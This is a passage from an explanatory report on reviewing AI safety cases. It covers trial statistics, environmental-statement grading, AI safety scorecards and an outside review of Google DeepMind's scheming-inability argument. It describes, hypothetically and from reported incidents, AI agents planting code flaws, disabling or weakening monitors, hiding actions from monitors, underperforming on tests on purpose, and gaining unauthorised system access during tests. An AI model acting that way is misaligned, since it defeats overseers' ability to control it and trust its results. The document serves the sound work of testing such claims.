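| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 40% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10% |

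The last column matters most when a failed attempt has no consequences. Larch will withdraw the agent if the review catches a planted flaw, but a failed attempt to reach the monitor might not set off any alarm.

Published figures need the same care. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 44% for Gemini 4 Neon and 13% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

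Whether 30 trials are enough depends on the claim. Larch's safety case allows 5% of planted flaws to get past the review. Suppose Larch repeats its 200-flaw test with a copy of the agent trained to hide flaws, and the review again misses three. The miss rate is 1.5%, with a 95% upper bound of about 3.8%. That leaves only about 1.2 percentage points for flaws that get through because the agent disabled the monitor, and 30 trials without a success cannot rule out a success rate of 9.5%. To support a success rate "below 1%", Larch needs 299 trials without a success, or 473 if there is one. Even then, Larch could claim only 90% confidence that both 95% bounds hold.

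Larch could easily get to 300 trials by running each of its 30 tasks ten times. But an agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again for the same reason, so the trials would not be independent. Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per task and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts at the same task. If *ρ* is 0.5, Larch's 300 trials count as about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound is 5.3%. If *ρ* is 1, they count as 30, and the bound returns to 9.5%. Larch can't estimate *ρ* from a test with no successes, so it should report the number of distinct tasks and the number of attempts at each. It should also describe how the tasks differ, because if all 30 are variations on three tricks, the effective number of tasks is closer to three.

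*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy across all similar questions. A safety case nearly always needs the second figure, which is less certain because the benchmark is only a sample. Two models can differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark but not across all similar questions.

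Developing prompts also uses up tasks. Evaluators who tune prompts on the same tasks they report will get misleading scores, so the International Network suggests, as a rough starting point, keeping 20–30% of tasks unseen until the final test. If Larch had split its 30 tasks that way, it would have had at most nine for the final test, and nine failures would give an upper bound of 28% on the success rate.

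### What more trials would not settle

These bounds apply only to the tasks Larch chose, run the way Larch ran them. The agent might be able to get round the monitor by persuading an engineer to switch it off, but if no task allows for that, Larch could run thousands of trials without finding out. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what the researchers actually measured and what claims that supports, as scientists do with each other's papers. In her example, a paper reports that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein, on the evidence that treated cells contain less of it, but the cells might instead be breaking the protein down faster. Similarly, a high score on written virology questions does not show that a model could guide a novice through laboratory work. The developer should explain why the task is a fair stand-in for the threat, which parts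 of the threat it leaves out, and whether it is easier or harder than what an attacker would have to do in practice.

A model may also fail a test because the developer did not try hard enough to bring out its abilities. McCaslin and colleagues cite 2023 research in which better prompting, tools or supporting software could each raise a model's scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models. Users keep finding such improvements after release, so STREAM also requires a forecast of how performance might rise over the next three to six months. Safeguards are another common cause of low scores. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, so the developer should report the number of refusals. SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone bypassed them. However, the training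 that removes safeguards can damage performance. On two chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without, so it is best to test both.

Testing models without safeguards carries risks. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards, and they reached the internet because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. Such a mistake can also distort the test result, since a model with internet access may look up the answers. Reviewers therefore need a description of the test environment as well as the prompts.

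When a model fails a dangerous-capability test, the result shows only that the testers did not get it to succeed with the people, time and methods they had. No amount of effort can prove that they found the model's limit. If the developer reports how many people worked on the test, for how long and with what methods, a reviewer can compare that with what a real attacker could have. Inability arguments like Google DeepMind's depend heavily on this comparison.

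The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. It might fail a capability test on purpose, or behave better than usual in a propensity test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes the two because propensity tests measure what a model tends to do. Extra trials don't help if the model recognises all of them, because they would all fail for the same reason, and 299 failures would be no better evidence than one.

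Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. The International Network advises them to report any they find and discuss how the results might be affected. It also warns that a model can recognise a test without writing so, and that measuring this is still an open research problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists among its limitations that those capabilities may be stronger, and test recognition more common, than the company believes. Admitting such a limitation helps a reviewer only if the developer also says which claims in its safety case would fail if these possibilities turned out to be true. For Larch, one such claim is that the agent is no better at hiding flaws in real use than in the test.

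### Keeping dangerous details from attackers

Some information that reviewers want to see would also help attackers, such as a prompt that gets past a safeguard or a test question that names a pathogen and describes how to modify it. The Frontier Model Forum also worries about attention hazards, where a report draws attention to a dangerous possibility without giving instructions.

But this justifies withholding only a small part of the report. An attacker learns very little from the number of trials, the model version, the human scores or the result that would have changed the conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues asked biosecurity experts and people familiar with company testing which criteria were sensitive, and changed or removed those. They allow a developer to black out most of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. Some evaluators keep their questions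 private for a different reason, to stop developers from training models on them. Gray Swan does this but still publishes its results and methods. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single question carries little risk.

The usual answer for details that really are dangerous is controlled disclosure, in which the developer shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. STREAM gives credit for this. Anthropic has taken a similar approach with its risk assessments more generally. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

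Readers then have to trust the outside body instead of the developer, and a bare statement that "elicitation followed best practice" gives them little reason to. SecureBio sets a better example with the rules for its own reports. It discloses which versions of the model it could use and says whether its access was inadequate. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable findings, and it states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Larch could follow the same rules without revealing how its monitor works if it showed the outside assessor all 30 tasks and transcripts and printed the assessor's statement next to the result.

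## Grading a report for completeness, with the record of environmental statements

Before asking whether a developer's conclusions are right, a reviewer can check whether the document covers everything it should. Environmental regulators have long experience of this. In many countries, a company that wants to build a mine, a pipeline or a large housing estate must first predict how the project will affect its surroundings in an environmental impact statement, which a public authority uses to decide whether to allow the project. The United States introduced the system in 1969, and other countries adapted it.

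Companies often pay consultants to write their environmental statements. *Quality of Environmental Impact Statements in Ghana* (Barimah, 2014) reviewed 30 statements, 80% of them written by consultants. The weakness of this arrangement is that the consultants' client wants a permit. *The Need for a Robust Review System* (Rathi, 2021) surveyed Indian consultants about the quality of such reports and received 14 replies. One opinion was that the reports can never be unbiased, because they are written to get the project approved.

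In India the consultant also presents the findings to the official committee. Rathi reports that the members rely on this presentation more than on the report, may consider eight to ten projects in a day, and recommend approval for almost every project. Indian rules specify who may sit on a committee but set no criteria for judging a report, and Rathi wants the committees to adopt some. Rathi thinks developers should be accountable for their own assessments, and doubts that having someone else choose the consultants would by itself improve quality.

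### How the Lee and Colley package works

One of the most widely used sets of criteria was first published by Norman Lee and Raymond Colley at the University of Manchester in 1990. *Reviewing the Quality of Environmental Statements and Environmental Appraisals* (Lee, Colley and colleagues, 1999), the later edition, groups 52 sub-categories into 17 categories and four review areas.

| Review area | Categories | Sub-categories | Something a reviewer checks |
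|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The project, its surroundings and the baseline | 5 | 18 | How much waste will the project produce, and how fast? |
| 2. Identifying and evaluating the main impacts | 5 | 15 | Are the predictions in measurable quantities? |
| 3. Alternatives and mitigation | 3 | 8 | Did the developer consider other sites? |
| 4. Communication of results | 4 | 11 | Does the statement play down the harm? |

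The baseline is the current state of the environment and how it would develop without the project. Mitigation means measures to avoid or reduce harm.

The reviewer first gives each sub-category a letter grade. An A means the authors did the task well and left out nothing important. C is "just satisfactory", D is "just unsatisfactory", and F means they did an important task very badly or not at all. To pass, the statement must contain enough information on the topic for a decision-maker to make an informed decision without seeking further advice. The reviewer then uses the sub-category grades to grade each category, the category grades to grade each area, and the area grades to grade the whole statement.

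At every level, the reviewer has to judge which items matter most. Lee and colleagues tell reviewers not to average the grades, and chose letters over numbers partly to discourage averaging. Two reviewers grade the statement separately, then reread the text where they differ and try to agree on a single set of grades. They also write a paragraph or two on the statement's main strengths and weaknesses.

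Reviewing a 50-page statement takes about three hours. The reviewers need to know the regulations and the basics of environmental assessment, but they don't have to be specialists. A developer can check its own draft against the same criteria.

Lee and colleagues report that reviewers largely agree, especially on the higher-level grades. But Rathi cites a study in which several reviewers used a European Commission checklist to assess the same environmental statement, and their results varied widely. Groups were more critical of the details than individuals were.

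### Grading a paragraph about lorry noise

Suppose a company wants to open a quarry near a village. Its statement says:

> Lorries will make 120 trips a day through the village. We estimated the noise with a standard traffic model, described in Appendix B, and the council's traffic counts. Residents may notice a slight increase in noise, which will not be significant.

This falls under the category "prediction of impact magnitude", which has three sub-categories.

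| Sub-category | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Agreed grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data are sufficient and the authors describe them | B | D | B. The second reviewer had missed the traffic counts in Appendix C |
| The method is suitable and the authors describe it | B | B | B |
| The prediction is in measurable quantities, or in words the authors define | C | E | E. The authors give no figure in decibels and do not define "slight" |

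The reviewers give the category a D because the authority cannot weigh the quarry's benefits against the noise without knowing how much noise to expect. Averaging the grades of B, B and E would give a C, which is a pass.

The statement as a whole could still pass. If the other four categories in the area are good, the reviewers might give the area a C. Lee and colleagues list the sub-categories that a statement must satisfy to meet the legal minimum, and these include the data but not a measurable prediction. The EIA Training Resource Manual's *Procedures for Reviewing EIA Reports* (2002), which adapts the package, is stricter in that a report scoring below C on any item marked as essential should go back to the developer. But a measurable prediction is not one of the essential items. An authority that looks only at the overall grade could therefore approve the quarry without noticing that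 the statement doesn't predict how loud the lorries would be.

### What the grades have found

Researchers have used versions of the package in many countries. *EIA report quality in protected areas in South Africa* (Huysamen, 2019) graded reports on projects in national parks. *A systematic quality assessment of Environmental Impact Statements* (Anifowose, Lawler and colleagues, 2016) graded statements from Nigeria's oil and gas industry. The table compares their results with Barimah's and with those for a sample from Bangladesh.

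| Sample | Unsatisfactory overall | Weakest parts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 statements in Ghana | 7% | Unbiased emphasis (100% unsatisfactory), size of impacts (83%) |
| 24 reports for South African national parks | 8% | Impacts, alternatives and mitigation |
| 30 statements in Bangladesh | 34% | Identifying and evaluating impacts (50%) |
| 19 oil and gas statements in Nigeria | 47% | Closing down the site (79%), defining impacts as changes from the baseline (74%) |

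The overall figures are hard to compare because the samples are small and the researchers used different methods. Ghana's regulator sends drafts back for correction, so Barimah graded statements that officials had already helped to improve. The Nigerian statements were confidential, so only one person could grade them, though that reviewer regraded six of them four weeks later as a check. Anifowose and colleagues also added a fifth review area, on closing down wells and pipelines, and the statements did worst in it, a weakness the original four areas would have missed.

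There is more agreement about where statements fail. They tend to describe the project and its surroundings well but do worse on the project's effects and the alternatives to it. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier studies. They think description is easier and more familiar to the writers, while alternatives are covered poorly because the assessment often starts after the developer has settled on a plan. Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI safety cases written after the model is finished.

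The analysis in the Nigerian statements was weak. Only 5 of the 19 used any predictive modelling. Most did not describe how the environment would develop without the project, so they had no baseline for measuring change. They rarely stated how uncertain the mitigation was or what harm would remain after it. Most covered site closure only with a promise to follow the government's guidelines.

Ghana's results show how a good overall grade can hide serious faults. All 30 statements failed on unbiased emphasis, mostly because they played down the harm. Twenty-five failed on predicting the size of impacts, yet all 30 passed the review area that contains this category, and 28 passed overall. Barimah says high grades elsewhere masked the omissions, and also describes adding up the marks at each level, which the package was meant to prevent.

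The quality of environmental statements can improve. In Britain, about a third of sampled statements were satisfactory in 1988–89, soon after the rules came in, and about three fifths were in 1990–91. Across eight European countries, the satisfactory share rose from 50% in 1990–91 to 71% in 1994–96. Lee and colleagues credit better guidance, training and experience. Huysamen also found that quality improved as South Africa revised its rules.

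Anifowose and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement overall between the earlier and later halves of their sample. They suggest that Nigeria lacked regular independent reviews that the people writing the statements could learn from. That may be right, but a comparison of ten statements with nine could easily miss a real improvement.

### Did the predictions come true?

If the quarry company replaced "a slight increase" with "an increase of 2 to 4 decibels", the reviewers would probably raise the grade from E to B. Even if the noise later rose by 9 decibels, the B would still be correct under the package's rules, because the company had given a figure, a range and a method.

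Lee and colleagues say that reviewers should look for weaknesses, omissions and concealment, which specialists can then investigate, and should not try to refute a statement's findings or replace them with their own. The EIA Training Resource Manual likewise warns that its grading tables are not enough for a full review and calls for a separate assessment of the scientific and technical work.

Someone has to go back after construction to find out whether predictions were accurate. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (Wood, Dipper and Jones, 2000) examined 865 predictions for 28 British projects, using site visits, interviews and documents to compare them with what had happened. Only 488 could be checked. Of these, 383 were accurate or nearly accurate, which is 78% of those checked but only 44% of the full sample. The authorities had to decide on the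 projects without knowing which predictions would turn out to be accurate.

Vague predictions can be rated accurate in such audits. In another audit, only 30% of impacts were clearly close to the forecast, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecast was so vague. Auditors might well have counted the quarry company's "slight increase" as accurate after a rise of 9 decibels.

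Audits of these predictions are rare. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, notes in *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment* that people in the field often complain about the lack of follow-up, and it counts only a handful of studies of predictive accuracy. Promised benefits are rarely checked either, although they often persuade authorities to accept environmental damage. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared the predicted and actual economic benefits of coal mines in British Columbia.

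It would help to grade a set of statements and then audit the same projects, to see whether the statements with better grades contained better predictions. Rathi cites a review that found little analysis of how well grading tools measure quality.

### Scorecards for AI safety frameworks

Graders of AI companies have mostly assessed safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, with 21 indicators to help graders apply them. Graders give a framework a letter from A to F on each criterion and do not combine the letters into a total.

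The rubric covers more than completeness. Under "credibility", graders estimate how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it. They look for a clear explanation of how the measures would work, evidence for that explanation, and agreement among experts. Under other criteria, they judge whether the company is likely to comply and whether its safety staff have enough resources and autonomy.

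Those are better questions than whether a topic appears in the document, but they are harder to answer consistently, as Alaga and colleagues admit. They suggest a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, read one another's anonymous reasons, discuss them and then grade again. This resembles the reconciliation step in the Lee and Colley package, and it carries the risk that people move towards the most prominent expert instead of the best argument. They also suggest an audit with access to confidential information. The paper contains only invented sample grades, so it does not show how real frameworks would score.

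Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, a non-profit, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For every score, they published the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can point to the exact judgement it disputes.

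The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, and a young industry would probably score low on it whatever its intentions. But a company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

The weakest parts of the frameworks resemble those of environmental statements. Most frameworks cover a few familiar risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but none commits its company to a process for finding new kinds of risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many frameworks promise that safeguards will be developed later, much as the Nigerian oil companies promised to follow the guidelines when the time came.

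The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on much more than their frameworks. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute collected public documents and survey answers, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew. The experts chose how to weigh the indicators within each domain. The institute then averaged the experts' grades for each domain and averaged the domain grades.

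| Company | Index: overall | Index: safety frameworks | Stelling and colleagues: framework score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Not graded |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | Not graded |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Not graded |
| Mistral | F | F | Not graded |

For the frameworks domain, the institute's experts used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, yet a reader would get very different impressions from "B-" and "34%". The difference is partly due to the standard each group applied. The groups may also have graded different documents, since in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had graded.

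A domain's name can mislead readers about what its ratings are based on. For example, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

Rankings also depend on which documents are graded. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues graded only the companies' frameworks, because these are formal commitments. Meta's framework was more explicit about how harm could arise. AI Lab Watch's scores also covered the companies' research and model cards.

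Reviewers of English land-use plans gave each environmental appraisal two grades, one for the appraisal on its own and one that took account of related planning documents. According to Lee and colleagues, none of the nine appraisals passed on its own, and one passed with the extra documents. An AI scorecard could show both grades, so that readers could see how much a company had put into its formal commitments and how much it had left to other documents.

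### What a high score would leave open

Both AI scorecards use averages, which can hide faults as Ghana's overall grades did. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, but Microsoft got 7% for identifying risks and 28% for treating them, while Amazon's scores were more even. Anthropic's C+ in the index combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for "existential safety", which covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI. The index's experts could give written reasons, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed.

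A bigger difficulty is that a framework consists largely of promises. Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are. A company could score well for having capability thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising outside audits even if it hires auditors who lack expertise or independence. It could also break its commitments, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results.

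The Future of Life Institute looks at more of what companies do, but it cannot verify their claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. Graders can also have conflicts of interest. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third in its ranking, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

Public grades may still push companies to do better, and they give regulators a list of gaps to ask about. Companies may also learn to write for the graders. Some of the Indian consultants told Rathi that reports focus on the prescribed structure and on how the committee will see them, and that people value length above content. Stelling and colleagues accept that public scoring could encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

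Grading is most useful as a quick first check. Larch could ask two employees from outside the team to grade its safety case on the ten items that an author should supply. The grading might take an afternoon. They could return the draft if the top claim, the hazard analysis or the list of known doubts got a grade below C.

Larch's draft would probably do well. Its log of doubts could earn an A for completeness even though one unresolved doubt leaves the top claim unsupported.

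## Testing the argument step by step

A document can earn good grades for completeness and still reach the wrong conclusion, so someone also has to test its reasoning. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, published a step-by-step method for this in 2007. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), a guide to drawing safety arguments as diagrams, gives it in four steps:

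1. Understand the argument, by picking out its claims, assumptions and evidence.
2. Check the structure for circular reasoning, claims without support and evidence without a purpose.
3. Check that the author has explained each step and term well enough for a reader to follow.
4. Criticise the argument, by asking whether the premises together are strong enough for the conclusion.

Each step takes more effort and knowledge than the one before. A reviewer who gets stuck should usually stop, since an argument may look weak in step 4 only because the author explained it badly. The working group says reviewers often need "industrial archaeology" just to find out what the argument is.

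The group also wants criticism to be specific, since "lack of coverage" helps an author more than "insufficient argument". If Larch had tested its agent only on flaws confined to one change, its evidence would lack coverage. If it had tested an earlier version of the agent, the evidence would lack relevance. Two tests that relied on the same faulty monitor log would not be independent, so the second would add little. Reviewers should then audit the evidence by checking that each item exists and supports its claim.

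A reviewer can object to an argument in two ways. A rebuttal offers evidence that a claim is false, such as an incident report about a failure that the developer said had never occurred. An undercutting objection accepts the premise but shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from it. For example, a driver doing 80 miles an hour seems to be breaking the speed limit, but that doesn't follow if the road is private.

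Reviewers can always think of another undercutting objection to an argument that falls short of proof, so they need a rule for when to stop. Assurance 2.0, the method behind Larch's five kinds of step, requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion.

### A fuller procedure

Later work gave reviewers better ways to disagree with a safety argument. Yuan and Kelly looked at how dialectics, a structured exchange of objections and replies, could help people review these arguments. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists dialectic among the additions to the group's standard. A reviewer can now draw an objection on the argument's diagram, and the author can draw a reply.

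The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, added more steps for examining matters outside the developer's argument, such as the decision it supports and the dangers it omits. The table combines the review's steps with Kelly's.

| Step | What the reviewers do |
|---|---|
| 1. Read alone | Each writes down doubts before hearing anyone else's |
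| 2. Fix the scope | Establish the decision, the harm, the system, the setting and the dates |
| 3. Check the logic | Ask of each step whether the lower claims could be true and the higher one false |
| 4. List defeaters | Attach each doubt to the claim, evidence or step it attacks |
| 5. Analyse the hazards | Work out how the system could cause harm, then compare the result with the developer's analysis |
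| 6. Weigh the evidence | Ask how likely each result would be if the claim were false |
| 7. Build counter-cases | Combine the strongest doubts into an argument that the case does not justify its conclusion |
| 8. Decide | Accept the case, accept it for a smaller decision, return it or reject it, and give reasons |

Having each reviewer read the case alone protects the team from groupthink. Reviewers should also list hazards before they read the developer's list, because people who have seen a list of dangers find it harder to think of others. Barrett and colleagues similarly advise reviewers to judge the remaining risk and the weakest parts of the case before they read the developer's view.

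This creates a practical problem, because a good safety case contains its own hazard analysis, and the reviewers read the case in step 1. The developer could put the analysis in a separate file and release it after step 5. Otherwise, two members of the team could skip the case at first and look for hazards using only the description of the system.

### Trying the procedure on Larch

Suppose three outsiders review Larch's case after Larch has closed its open defeater. While checking the logic, one of them finds a gap in Larch's answer to an earlier doubt. Larch had worried that the agent might split a flaw across two changes, so the monitor now reads each change together with the changes from the previous month. But the case covers three months, so the agent could plant half a flaw in March and the other half in May. Turning off the agent's memory would not prevent this, because it could find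 the first half again by reading the code.

In their own hazard analysis, the reviewers find a hazard that is missing from Larch's list of five. The agent also writes tests, and it could write weak ones that let the engineers' own mistakes through. Larch's top claim doesn't cover this hazard because it is limited to flaws that the agent plants.

The most serious doubt is about the number in the top claim. Larch expected to withdraw the agent before it made ten attempts, which would keep the added risk within the 1 in 100 per quarter that the board will accept.

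The reviewers turn this into a counter-case:

- Sixty engineers use copies of the same model at the same time.
- Whatever leads one copy to plant a flaw could lead the others to do so on the same morning.
- Larch may need a day to withdraw the agent.
- The agent could therefore make 60 attempts before Larch stops it, and 60 attempts could add up to a 6-in-100 chance of a large loss.

Even if Larch's top claim and all three of its lower claims were true, the board would still be accepting up to six times the risk it agreed to. The counter-case shows that Larch has not justified its decision, though not that the agent will plant anything, so the reviewers return the case. The counter-case also suggests a remedy, which is to hold every change for a day before it goes live.

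### How six outsiders reviewed Google DeepMind's argument

The April 2026 review used nearly all of these steps on a real case. Six reviewers from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London each spent about one day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Together they knew about system safety, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Google DeepMind clarified its top claim before the project started and was able to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

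The argument they examined has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both statements are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. The reviewers therefore had to ask whether the statements were true and exactly what they covered.

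The first problem was the scope of the top claim, which is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The abstract uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". The text mostly discusses harm through scheming, but the claim, read literally, also covers harm from a misaligned model that never schemes. The reviewers also found that the paper doesn't define severe harm, the system or "internal deployment".

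The reviewers drew their own system description because one was missing. It has eleven components, including the model, its memory, its tools, the monitors and the people who approve its work. They say Google DeepMind tested only the model. Yet the other components can supply what the model lacks. For example, a prompt can include where the model is running, and memory can let the model learn about its surroundings over many sessions.

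Two members then checked the logic, each taking one branch and criticising the other's work. The published list has 20 defeaters, 10 of which are marked as already identified by Google DeepMind. These include the possibilities that an AI could act too fast for human oversight, that the tests might be too hard or too specific, and that the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy. Google DeepMind said its case would hold for the near future anyway, but did not explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

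One of the reviewers' additions concerns the words "at least one". If a stealthy model's prompt contained everything it needed to know, the model could do severe harm without situational awareness. Showing that Gemini lacks situational awareness would then not be enough. The reviewers recommend arguing that Gemini lacks both stealth and situational awareness, so that the case still holds if one of them turns out to be sufficient for severe harm.

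### Could severe harm happen without stealth?

The first branch depends on the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind labels the support for this "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph saying that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over the company. They call this an intuitive analogy. The analogy assumes that companies will watch AI agents as closely as employees, and that the two are alike in the ways that matter for oversight.

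The reviewers looked for counter-examples and chose two as the clearest. One was the CrowdStrike outage, which cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The other happened on August 1, 2012, when a faulty code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

Knight Capital is a weak counter-example because its loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were also both accidents, so neither shows that someone could plan such a change and get it past the same controls.

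A case that the reviewers mention only in an appendix may be a better example. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on positions that one of its traders had deliberately hidden. The trader was not among the world's most skilled saboteurs, although Google DeepMind could reply that he was unusually good at hiding positions because he had worked in the department that processed trades.

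The reviewers also worked out four risk pathways, or routes by which the model could lead to severe harm. In one, a misaligned model weakens a monitor or a safety test while helping to write it, and a more capable successor exploits the gap months later. In another, an engineer gives a coding agent too much access. The agent changes some settings, a colleague approves the change, and Google's cloud service fails for hospitals and airlines. The reviewers think this second pathway would require only the ability to write code, so it could happen even if Google DeepMind is right that Gemini lacks both stealth and situational awareness.

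This is a strong objection to the top claim as written, but it does not affect the narrower claim about scheming, since the agent in the cloud example is not scheming. Google DeepMind could answer by narrowing the top claim, as the reviewers suggest, but it would then need a separate argument about accidents before it could rely on the case to show that internal use is safe.

### What the test results were worth

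Google DeepMind supports the second branch with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Two reviewers rated the results' support for each claim as strong, moderate, weak, mixed/neutral or disconfirming.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on these tests | Moderate |
| It lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
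| It does not reliably show the aware behaviour these tests measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

The ratings fall from moderate to weak because the model could fail the tests for reasons other than lacking the ability they measure. In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model has to notice that it can finish a task only by changing a configuration file. It might fail all nine because it gives up easily or handles tools badly. The reviewers count the eleven tests as about three distinct ones.

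The stealth tests vary more in how informative they are. The reviewers give most weight to two of them, in which the model has to hide evidence of its actions or word forbidden content so that a monitor misses it. A stealthy model should do well on both, so Gemini's poor results are some evidence that it isn't stealthy. Failing a test of long-term rule-breaking is weaker evidence, because a model could also fail it by planning badly.

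The two reviewers found that the exercise made them look at the evidence from different angles, but that the ratings were "not directly useful". They recommend the exercise only if time permits. They decided against publishing numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlap.

The reviewers' caution seems right. One appendix treats two of the stealth tests as little evidence about stealth either way, while another counts the same two as weak evidence against Google DeepMind's claim. The useful result is that the tests measured something different from what the company needs to know, and the reviewers could have explained that without a scale.

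### The three counter-cases

The reviewers then combined their doubts into three counter-cases, each directed at something the safety case depends on.

| Counter-case | Main points |
|---|---|
| The test results do not justify the conclusion | The model may have underperformed on purpose. The tests are narrow and overlap. They record what the model did, not what it could do |
| The reliance on human oversight is unjustified | The case never says who reviews what, or how quickly they can step in. AI can produce more than people can check, and reviewers get tired and come to trust it |
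| Testing the model is not enough | The case does not show that the company controls updates, protects its tests from tampering, resists commercial pressure or employs competent safety staff |

The counter-case about oversight is the most convincing, partly because it uses Google DeepMind's own results. In one test, current models could sway people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. The counter-case also clearly lists what the developer needs to supply, starting with a description of who oversees the model and evidence that they catch problems.

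The other two are partly objections to the way all AI developers work. The reviewers argue that no known method can show the very low failure rates expected of safety-critical systems through outside testing alone. That may be true, but it would count against any safety case that rests on behavioural tests. Their complaint that Google DeepMind has no proof against deliberate underperformance is similar, since nobody can yet give such a proof for any model. The company could more easily answer a question about what it did to make underperformance less likely or easier to detect, and the reviewers say it did nothing.

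### Was the document meant to support a decision?

The reviewers held the safety case to the standard for a deployment decision and found important gaps, but they doubted whether Google DeepMind had meant it to support such a decision. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, which suggests that it played some part in the decision to deploy. The company's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, which suggests that the case was research. The reviewers listed 14 possible purposes for it, including supporting deployment, offering other developers a template and heading off regulation.

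A research paper does not need a full hazard analysis or a named person to accept the remaining risk, so it would be unfair to criticize one for lacking them. It does need to define its terms and support its premises, so the objections to the term "severe harm" and to the oversight premise apply whether the document is a research paper or a safety case.

The reviewers also praised the tests as thoughtful and the argument as clearly presented, and they commended Google DeepMind for releasing the tests for anyone to use. They noted that arguing from inability avoids the harder problem of proving that the model shares its developer's aims. Much of their criticism was possible only because the company had published its argument in detail.

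The team says that with closer contact it could have rejected the case early for its unclear scope and asked for the missing documents. Instead, it spent time reconstructing the system and its hazards. A developer that wants a quick review therefore has good reason to settle the scope first.

The first reading was also surprisingly productive. The members' combined lists already included many of the doubts in the final paper, and experienced members had found more of them. When the team returned to the lists at the end, it found several points it had never followed up, including that a model would not need stealth if nobody was monitoring it effectively. The first reading suggests that a few experienced people could find many of the main problems in days, although the longer review tied those problems to particular claims and added the counter-examples.

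One review cannot show how well the method works, and this team was not neutral, because one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped devise Assurance 2.0. Nobody gave the same safety case to a second team using another method, or to experts using no method.

### How many faults do reviewers miss?

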